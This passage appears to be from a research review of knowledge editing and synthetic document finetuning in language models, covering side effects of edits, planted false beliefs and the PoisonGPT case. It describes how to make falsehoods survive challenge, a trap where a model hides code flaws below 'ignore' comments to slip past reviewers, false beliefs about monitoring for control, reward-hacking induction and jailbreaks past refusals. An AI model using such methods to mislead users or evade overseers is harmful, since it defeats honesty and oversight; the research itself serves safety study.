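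Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, tested whether editing a fact about one person affects a model's answers about other people. Their dataset, Seesaw-CF, has 3,516 edits to a person's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language. For 2,108 of the edits, they tested other people for whom the new value is the true one. If an edit changes someone's native language from Dutch to English, one test question asks for Barack Obama's. In some of these tests, the model became less confident in the right answer, even though it matched the value the edit had introduced. When the MEND method changed a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries, perhaps because the training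 data contains more about them.

Mistral-instruct had the worst of these losses among five models edited with MEMIT. It lost confidence in about a third of the 30 combinations of racial group and property. Editing one property of a person also affected what models produced for other properties. GPT-J named the right field of work for 24% of people before an edit to their gender, 7% after a MEMIT edit and 2% after a MEND edit.

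Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a small model from scratch on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings. Each fact stated which entity lies one to four places away from another. The model's internal representations came to mirror the rings. When they used ROME to change a single fact, the ring in the representations lost its shape, and the model got facts about other entities wrong. The farther the edit moved an entity around the ring, the greater the damage. They found similar distortion for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, though the detailed evidence comes from the small model. If large models store real facts in a similar way, an edit that moves one entity will also disturb those around it.

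### Conflicts between the new fact and the old ones

Even an edit that changes only its target fact leaves the model with related facts that are inconsistent with it. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) named two side effects, knowledge conflict and knowledge distortion, and warned that conflict could increase hallucination. *OneEdit* (2024) describes two common conflicts. A coverage conflict arises when two edits give the same subject and relation different objects, for example when one edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and a later one places it in Madrid. A reverse conflict arises when a fact disagrees with its inverse, for example when the model stores that the tower is in Rome but also that Paris has the tower. Repeated edits can cause knowledge distortion. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT leave remnants of each earlier edit in the weights, and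 the model ends up storing several incompatible versions of one fact.

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, studied how such conflicts affect conversation. They used MEMIT to plant one false fact at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat, and kept 50 cases from the MQuAKE data in which the edit had succeeded. GPT-4 then played a user who approached the edited fact through related topics without revealing the new answer, and human annotators read every dialogue.

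In 38% of the dialogues, the model first gave the false answer, then returned to the original one. In another 22%, it denied its earlier answer and settled on neither fact. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. The model still identified Dawkins as a biologist, and when the conversation turned to his profession, it contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

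The annotators found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the dialogues. The model described the United Kingdom as "bordered by several countries, including China (across the Pacific Ocean)" and claimed that nuclear power plants had influenced Southern hip hop. In 16% of the dialogues, it said something real was fictional. For example, it called the actress Ellie Kemper a character played by Elizabeth Banks. Ma and colleagues infer that the model makes up content to support its confusion or to avoid answering. Only 8% of the dialogues showed neither confusion nor hallucination.

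Fifty dialogues with one old model are a small sample, and Llama-2-7B-chat also makes things up without any editing, so the edits may not have caused all of the 78%. A larger test on CounterFact supports the finding about confusion. When a user questioned the edited fact, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer in 24.2% of cases, the original one in 33.9%, and apparently neither in the remaining 40% or so. With in-context editing, the model gave the new answer 99.7% of the time when asked directly, but only 1.3% of the time when the user questioned it.

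### Drift and contradiction in longer texts

An edited model can also contradict itself when nobody is questioning it. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two passages for each edit, one about the edited subject and one about something closely related, such as the Champ de Mars, the park next to the Eiffel Tower. The prompts listed properties to cover, for instance the architect or nearby landmarks.

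Computer science students rated pairs of passages for 12 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. They scored each pair from 1 to 7 on nine statements about whether the passages reflected the edit, kept to the old facts, avoided contradictions, stayed on topic and sounded natural. The passages came from the unedited model, from the model after a ROME edit, and from Rosati and colleagues, who wrote theirs as if the edit were true. For a larger comparison, the researchers trained a smaller language model on ratings from GPT-4 and the students, then used it to score 300 edits made with each of five methods.

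Rosati and colleagues use "factual drift" for a loss of agreement with facts that were true before the edit. They also measured self-contradiction, both within a passage and between the two. The average scores for Llama-2-7B-chat show the pattern:

| Method | Subject passage reflects the edit | Subject passage keeps the old facts | The two passages agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
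| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| IKE (in-context) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

ROME and MEMIT installed the false fact best but caused the most drift, with fine-tuning close behind. MEND caused little drift but often failed to make the edit at all. In-context editing installed the fact well and caused little drift.

After an edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney, the model also gave the band a different subgenre and different members. After an edit to the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard, the model described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. In another passage, the model credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple.

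Some factual drift follows from the edit itself. In an example from the students' instructions, a passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Italy, fails to keep the old fact "The Eiffel Tower is located in France." That change is part of the intended falsehood, not a hallucination. Human writers also had to make such changes, but their passages were still more consistent with the old facts than ROME's. Most of ROME's extra drift is therefore probably error, although this comparison rests on 12 edits.

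The evidence on self-contradiction is weaker, because the students agreed no better than chance on whether a passage contradicted itself or the other passage. Agreement was much higher in a separate exercise, where the researchers labeled whether a passage supported or contradicted particular statements. Their labels also showed more drift after ROME edits.

The usual short tests missed these problems because they check only the next few words after a prompt. A model can complete "The iPod was created by" with "Nintendo" and pass, regardless of what it would have written next. Rosati and colleagues compared short tests with evaluations of longer passages on the same edits. Whether a passage reflected the edit correlated only weakly with the short-test scores, at 0.10 to 0.17. Factual drift and self-contradiction had almost no correlation with those scores, at −0.08 to 0.05. A method's edit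 success and locality scores are therefore very poor predictors of how many errors its longer texts will contain.

### What happened to descriptions of people

Halevy and colleagues used longer texts to look for a more specific harm. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote about the same person, one before a MEMIT edit and one after. They judged which text showed more sexism, racism and other flaws. A positive average score means the texts written after the edit showed more of that flaw.

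Sexism rose clearly after gender edits, averaging 0.509. Citizenship edits increased xenophobia (0.172), the insertion of religion (0.081), racism (0.059) and classism (0.051). Edits to a person's field of work had no significant effect. After one gender edit, the model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". After another edit made the mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as "a legal concept that emerged in the wake of the Holocaust".

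Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits changed Europeans to citizens of countries in Asia, Africa or the Middle East. The comparison is therefore largely between texts about men and texts about women, or between texts about Europeans and texts about people from elsewhere. GPT-J may simply write worse things about women and non-Europeans, edited or not. Texts by the unedited model about real women would help separate that bias from damage done by the edit. However, Halevy and colleagues also report that the edited model often referred to people as animals or objects after such edits, which prejudice about women does not explain.

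### How a single edit can break a model

Some single edits damage a model so badly that it produces nonsense on every subject. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) tracked this damage using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 37 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37.25 after a typical ROME edit and 7,751.07 after the worst one. Single ROME edits from CounterFact caused collapses, defined as a perplexity above 1,000, in all three models tested. Most of these edits had a single common word as their subject, placed at the start of the prompt.

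*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the collapses to the code. The key k* appears four times in the ROME formula and has to be the same vector each time, but the published program did not use it consistently. Such a mismatch can change the size of the edit. In the earlier toy case, where C is the identity and k* = (1, 0), the denominator (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* equals 1. If one of its two keys were instead (0.01, 1), the denominator would equal 0.01, and the correction to the matrix would be a hundred times larger.

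This also suggests why the subject's position matters. When the subject comes first in a prompt, its actual key can be far from the key ROME uses, which is averaged over random preceding text.

Using the key consistently solves most of the problem. *Rebuilding ROME* presents two corrected versions, r-ROME and p-ROME. r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller, and its edits carried over better to rewordings but succeeded slightly less often on the edited question. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a similar repair, C-ROME. It kept the models stable, but in the cases that had previously caused collapse, the new fact often failed to appear. The edit had stored the fact under the averaged key, and a question that began with the subject produced a different key. Putting random text before the question restored edit success to between 91% and 100%, but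 only 17% to 33% of rewordings worked.

Small models can break after very few edits. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, scored zero on four general benchmarks after ten ROME edits. Even a model that guesses gets some answers right, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The smaller one kept its scores after 100 MEMIT edits, but its score on MMLU, a test with four options per question, was about 24% from the start. That is no better than guessing, so keeping that score is weak evidence that the edits did no harm.

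### Collapse after many edits

Even with the formula corrected, accumulated edits can damage a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Until about round ten, the edits worked and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, held steady. Edit success and GLUE scores then fell quickly, to almost nothing by round 20. Several methods designed for long series of edits, including AlphaEdit, delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

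Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix W into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ, scales it by a number σᵢ and sends it out along an output direction uᵢ. The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from only the largest parts, those making up 5% of the sum of all the σ values, the model recovered 62.6% of its original GLUE performance. Random changes of a fixed size did great harm when they affected the largest parts and almost none when they affected the smallest. Over the 20 rounds of editing, the directions of the largest parts gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original directions.

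Their repair, REVIVE, filters each update. It writes the update as a sum of terms αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ is the amount of change from input direction j to output direction i. It then deletes every term in which either direction belongs to the k largest parts of the original matrix, and applies only the rest. With this filter, MEMIT reached 83.45% edit success on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits from the zsRE question set. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach with up to 20,000 edits.

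The repair reduces unintended errors, but it also makes intended ones easier to plant, because the model can keep working normally while it repeats thousands of inserted falsehoods. Inserting that many this way without the repair would soon make the model unusable.

### New facts and hallucination in fine-tuning

The studies so far mostly used false facts, but research on fine-tuning shows that true facts can also cause hallucination if they are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, collected 170 answers per question, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with true answers, varying the share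 of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it began to get other things wrong, and a simple linear equation described the effect well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of the set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of the set)

Each unknown fact the model learned lowered its accuracy slightly more than each known fact raised it. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had always got right before, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on facts it could already recall reliably. Learning where a place is located could even make answers about who founded a company less accurate, although that effect was smaller. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned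 few of the unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues count any such lost answer as a hallucination, whether the model has forgotten the fact or still stores it but answers wrongly. They tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) later reproduced the effect. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the researchers removed the new facts from the training set, accuracy stayed stable, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

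Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained the model on facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. In some runs, they replaced all the people in one category of question, such as fields of study, with people who were not in the first round of training. The model's accuracy on the original people in that category fell by more than half, and it also did worse on real facts from Wikidata. A small number of new facts did severe damage when they filled the whole category, but the same number did much less when mixed with facts from the first round.

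Dang and colleagues found that the model now attended less to the person's name and relied more on the wording around it. The errors therefore spread to questions with similar wording, even when they meant something different. Adding a few known facts at the end of training largely repaired this.

### How much of the harm comes from falsity

Rosati and colleagues' data allow a fairly direct comparison. For 100 zsRE questions, they made two edits with each method, one to a false answer and one to the true answer. These are the scores for keeping the old facts in Llama-2-7B-chat, where higher is better:

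| Method | Subject passage, true edit | Subject passage, false edit | Related passage, true edit | Related passage, false edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| ROME | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| MEMIT | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| IKE (in-context) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

In passages about the edited subject, true edits with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning lowered scores by 50% to 62% as much as false edits did. This ratio varied widely between models. With ROME, it was about four-fifths in the base version of Llama-2-7B but only a sixth in GPT-J, where all the scores were low. In the related passages, only the false edits did harm.

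The comparison probably overstates how much falsity matters. The model already gave the target answer before 58% of the true edits but only 24% of the false ones, so the true edits had less to change. A true edit can also help the model get related facts right, which hides some of the damage. A false edit loses points for its logical consequences, as when a model edited to place a tower in Rome is marked down for no longer placing it in France.

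Other results also show harm from true edits. In *DocMEdit*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models revise the introductions of Wikipedia articles after edits with real updates from 2023 and 2024. For Llama 2, the score for preserving names and other entities in unrelated parts of the text fell from 55.4 to 34.9 with MEMIT and to 39.2 with fine-tuning. Human ratings of coherence fell from 1.05 to about 0.6. When Huang and colleagues used editing to correct models' real mistakes, most methods had only limited success, including at leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged (locality).

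In Nishi and colleagues' ring experiment, corrections and false edits both distorted the model's representations, and the damage depended on how far the edit moved the entity. That distance may best explain what falsity adds to the damage. The ROME formula represents the gap between the old value and the new one, but not whether the new one is true. A false fact tends to be further than a correction from what the model has stored, and it leaves more related facts in conflict, though a surprising true fact could have the same effect.

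Distance from stored knowledge cannot fully explain the hallucinations. Dang and colleagues used facts about invented people, which contradicted nothing the model had learned, and training on them still caused hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues also considered using fake facts, but decided against it because they might behave differently from real ones. Their experiment therefore does not test whether fine-tuning on falsehoods causes more hallucination than fine-tuning on the same number of unfamiliar truths.

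## False facts taught through synthetic documents

A locate-and-edit method writes one false statement into a model and leaves related facts unchanged, which is one reason edited models often contradict themselves or drop the new fact when a user questions it. Synthetic document finetuning also teaches the model related claims that fit the false one. A language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where the false claim is true, with causes, consequences and experts to support it, and researchers train another model on them. The trained model can use these details to reason and answer objections, so the falsehood affects more of its answers and is harder for a doubtful user to expose.

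*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit by measuring belief depth, meaning how far a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. "Belief" is shorthand here. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word to mean behaving consistently with a claim in many contexts, and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in a fuller sense.

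### The background story

For each false fact, the process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the fact is true. The description specifies details that a subject-relation-object triple leaves out. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the Earth's year might have to change, and the context can specify whether it does.

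One context describes "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", an invented tendency of traders to choose prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. It credits the discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi and cites an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans at Stanford, and a hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate.

A language model used each context to plan and write many kinds of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. Writing the synthetic documents cost roughly $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model. In the main experiments, they taught one fact at a time to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

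The variety of the documents had little effect on the model's direct answers but a large effect on whether it used the claim in related reasoning. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, so a planted falsehood does not seem to need a trusted source.

The 24 facts fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of a planted claim | Truth |
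|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F | The usual temperature is 350°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal cracks | It does not |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 | They rejected it |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | The government fell |

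The published list of facts appears to contain at least one mistake. It includes the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened, so the list probably gives the true version of that event instead of the planted one.

### From an oven setting to a maintenance budget

The cake claim shows that a model can use a planted fact in contexts far from its original wording. A model trained on the documents answers 450°F (about 230°C) when asked directly for the best baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues then gave it tasks that require a temperature but don't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe.

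Another question asks about safety protocols in commercial bakery kitchens, where hotter ovens would matter. The question most distant from the false fact asks for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. In Slocum and colleagues' example estimate, the trained model relied on the 450°F figure.

A budget that is wrong for this reason should be counted with the intended falsehood, even if none of the documents mentioned maintenance. The error is also harder to catch than a wrong oven temperature, which a cook can check in any recipe book, because someone who reads only the budget's total can't see the false claim behind it.

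Across the 24 facts, both the document-trained models and the prompted ones often used the planted claims in tasks and indirect reasoning, though less so in tasks that involved egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One published comparison asks for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and quantitative finance in the northeastern United States:

| Method | Uses the invented Fibonacci effect? | Programs | Students per program | Estimate |
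|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Yes | 14 | 68 | $66.0 million |
| Prompting | Yes | 23 | 20 | $23.0 million |
| AlphaEdit | No | 17 | 25 | $23.4 million |

These are single answers, and the gap comes largely from different guesses about enrollment, so they don't measure how much the falsehood changed the result. The $66 million also includes $12.7 million of "research partnership revenue", which is not tuition and is not in the background story. This looks like a hallucination, although one of the 40,000 documents might have mentioned it, and checking them would be tedious. It is much harder here than after a one-sentence edit to tell what researchers supplied from what the model made up.

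The comparison also suited AlphaEdit poorly, because the method is built to replace one object with another. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence edits, many of which had long phrases instead of a simple subject or object. Adding more rewrites of each claim did not reliably help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poor at planting a narrative, which it was not designed to do.

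The scores come from another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, which for estimates included any that mentioned neither claim. A high score therefore means that most of the remaining answers fitted the false claim, but the remaining answers could be a minority of all answers.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a follow-up on two small Llama models, found that planted facts spread less consistently to related claims. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cake documents raised measured confidence in the planted claim by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but confidence in related claims fell by 0.02. In the 3-billion-parameter model, confidence in related claims rose by 0.27. How far a planted fact spreads seems to depend on the model, and Slocum and colleagues developed their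 method on the same Llama model they used for their main results.

### Whether the model gives the claim up

Prompting was almost as good as training on documents at spreading a claim, but much worse at making the model stick to the claim when challenged. For the Kansas vote, Slocum and colleagues warned each model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense. The document-trained model still replied that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered that voters had defeated it.

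In another test, each model answered the question about the vote. The researchers then told it that a different language model with some false beliefs had written that answer, and asked it to find the error. The document-trained model questioned a detail about a six-week abortion ban but repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found and corrected that claim.

Slocum and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each claim over four turns. The document-trained model defended the Kansas result with details from its background story, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model ended by calling its own account "problematic". Claude's argument was not very strong, though. Claude mainly objected that a four-point margin could not have had such immediate legal effects, but a narrow vote can be just as binding as a large one.

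For most of the 24 facts, the warning likewise lowered the document-trained models' scores only slightly but the prompted models' scores substantially. This fits Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that in-context edits almost always disappeared once a user questioned them.

When a wrong answer would cause real harm, document-trained models were also much less likely to drop subtle falsehoods and false past events than models instructed to pretend that the same claims were true. Training a model to avoid harm may therefore offer little protection against these falsehoods, because the model has no sign that the answer is harmful.

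Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted facts either, whichever way it was extended. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

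The document-trained models gave up the falsehood much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account had a similarly strong effect on the unedited model, which had known the truth. Searching could therefore lead an assistant to correct a planted falsehood or to adopt a new one.

### What the model's internal states show

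A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements unrelated to the planted facts, then applied it to pairs made up of a planted claim and the corresponding true statement. They counted a pair as a success for the planted claim only if the probe classified that claim as true and the true statement as false.

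Models trained on synthetic documents and prompted models both passed this test for most facts, except the most egregious. But the prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, so passing the test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and included 20 other topics they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. This probe had a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from everything true.

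It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all five false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The later misses are not very surprising, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted those events. The earlier misses are more surprising, since its original training data probably included the truth.

When the probe identifies a falsehood, the model does not necessarily disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have partly responded to that difference.

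### Why blatant falsehoods stay brittle

The method's clearest limit is that it works less well on implausible claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which applied the law in a physics problem but identified the true version when shown both side by side.

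The cake claim is also graded egregious, so a model can repeat a claim and act on it without holding it firmly. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' work, suggests that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. The gravity results fit that description well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers have to check each planted fact separately, because success in planting a fact depends so much on its content.

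Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which false facts a model would adopt from the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer in a two-way choice. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The result is better evidence for the effect of plausibility than the earlier comparisons of false edits with real updates, which differed in several other ways. Egregious claims also needed a larger number of distinct documents. When the researchers replaced 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones, agreement with one such claim fell from 80% to 50%, while agreement with the more plausible claims fell little.

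This limit is not very reassuring when it comes to misinformation. People would quickly notice a model that got gravity wrong. A false claim about the result of a local vote or a property of Roman concrete is easier to plant and less likely to make a reader suspicious.

In tests on several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, six planted facts took hold at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was trained on synthetic conversations because it could not be trained on documents, was among the most receptive. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 would resist better.

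### Planted facts in unrelated answers

Training on synthetic documents alone also makes the model bring up the planted subject where it doesn't belong. In one false story, the drug Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support from US advisers. When asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. It also included the drug's false trial result in a scene for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

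This happens because almost every training document is about the same subject. A model learns by predicting text, and in such a collection Relyvrio is nearly always a good guess. Adding web documents weakens the habit because half of the training text is then about other subjects.

Slocum and colleagues also put the same short tag at the start of each synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag. The model could then learn to associate documents about Relyvrio with the tag rather than with text in general. Together, the two measures greatly reduced unprompted mentions of Relyvrio and had little effect on the planted belief, although the models still mentioned it somewhat more often than before training.

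They do not make the model more truthful. The model now states the falsehood mainly when a question calls for it, which is when a reader has least reason to find it odd. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this kind of training can still leave traces in a model's activations.

The training may also weaken the model's distinction between other true and false statements. The follow-up on small Llama models used a probe to score 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". In the 8-billion-parameter model before training, true statements averaged 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to 0.78 after training on the cake documents, and to 0.67 after training on documents claiming that arithmetic gives different results in different places. Two sets of ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged.

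A change of subject or style could explain part of the loss that the follow-up attributes to false content. Training on math problems reduced the gap to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake documents caused. The experiment also does not show that the model hallucinated more, because a smaller gap is not the same as a wrong answer.

### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues tried an obvious safeguard, marking the documents as false. They opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they specified which parts were untrue, and in another they called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

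The labels weakened the models' learning of egregious false claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the models easily identified the labeled documents as untrustworthy. Either they didn't use that ability during training, or they learned the content regardless. Labels in synthetic conversations had much the same effect.

The planted facts did not take hold when the researchers trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend those facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Putting the same instruction in front of documents instead was only partly effective.

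Slocum and colleagues suspect that the model learned the false answers as part of a role and kept them separate from its normal answers, but they did not test this directly. The document tag also marked every synthetic document, yet the model still learned the falsehood. The instruction to play a part therefore probably made the difference, not the presence of a marker. A warning at the top of a false text may not protect a model trained on it, even if it protects a human reader.

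### Why safety researchers plant false facts

Much of this research aims to make AI systems safer. Wang and colleagues describe four uses:

- creating models with known false beliefs about themselves or their situation, to study how dangerous behavior arises;
- replacing dangerous knowledge with harmless errors;
- setting traps (honeypots) that lead a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, to reveal itself;
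- giving such a model false beliefs about security and monitoring, so that it is easier to control.

The partial replication explains the reasoning behind the last two. A plan to escape human control may have many points of failure, and a model that cannot trust its own knowledge has more trouble carrying it out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that researchers might train models to hold false beliefs and to lie about them, which would help test lie detectors.

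To replace dangerous knowledge, Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four topics, including the poison ricin and Molotov cocktails. When they then used a very long prompt to get past its refusals, the model almost always gave the false version, such as a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice, baking soda and mint.

However, the training seems to have made the model somewhat easier to manipulate. A different, automated attack got past the edited model's refusals but failed on the original, and a standard safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The edited model still gave only false instructions after that attack.

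In the trap experiment, researchers told a model to hide security flaws in code and taught it the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments, which could lead a reviewer to the flaws, even though it recognized the claim as false when comparing it with the true version. Putting the claim in the prompt also worked, so the experiment does not show that synthetic documents were necessary.

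The same kind of training can also be done without falsehoods. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored could make that behavior more or less common. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used synthetic documents to teach models the specification for how they should behave.

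Wang and colleagues also discuss the possible harms of deliberately deceiving models. Current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false knowledge. Whether models have preferences that deserve moral consideration is an open question, which Wang and colleagues consider a reason for caution. They also warn that models may stop trusting what people tell them if they come to expect people to routinely alter their beliefs. Developers would then find it harder to convince a model of something true and important.

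They advise caution about using the method outside research. They recommend that a developer who does use it on a widely available model announce the decision publicly and tell the model that it has been trained this way, though not necessarily which facts are false.

Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model about this training would not undo it. Before planting the false facts, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article, and it accepted the facts just as readily. A developer could therefore disclose the practice to the model without making the training much less effective, but the model would still be unable to tell which of its facts were false.

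## How false text from an edited model could reach people

A model edited with false facts misleads nobody while it stays on a researcher's computer. The false text spreads only if someone shares the model, someone else uses it and publishes its output, and people or other models accept that output as true. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | State of the evidence |
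|---|---|
| Someone shares an edited model under a misleading name | Demonstrated in public in 2023 |
| A developer trains it further and the false fact survives | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
| Someone publishes its text | Argued only |
| Other models repeat the false fact | Simulated |
| Readers believe it | Tested with models told to mislead, not with edited ones |
| The text enters a later model's training data | Argued only |

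### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin, instead of Neil Armstrong, as the first man on the moon. In *PoisonGPT*, the company's own account, Huynh and Hardouin report that Mithril Security then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a website where people share open models. It used the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI, the real developer of GPT-J. Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads the wrong model for a history chatbot, which then answers most questions normally but gets the moon landing wrong.

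Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen to see whether a routine check would catch the edit. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%, and they conclude that ordinary tests can hardly detect such a change. But ToxiGen tests for hateful language, so one edit about the moon landing was unlikely to affect the score. They also state that the edited model stays accurate on every prompt except the target, which a ToxiGen score cannot establish. ROME's poor locality scores in later tests suggest that its edits affect other prompts too.

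Hugging Face disabled the model's page after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. By then people had downloaded it just over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page had carried a disclaimer that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but the planted falsehood was not disclosed there. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that real use was "rather unlikely". A Hugging Face spokeswoman replied that deceptive content broke the company's rules. She described Mithril's framing as advertising, since Mithril was selling a way to certify where models come from. She agreed, however, that current methods of examining models can miss important behavior.

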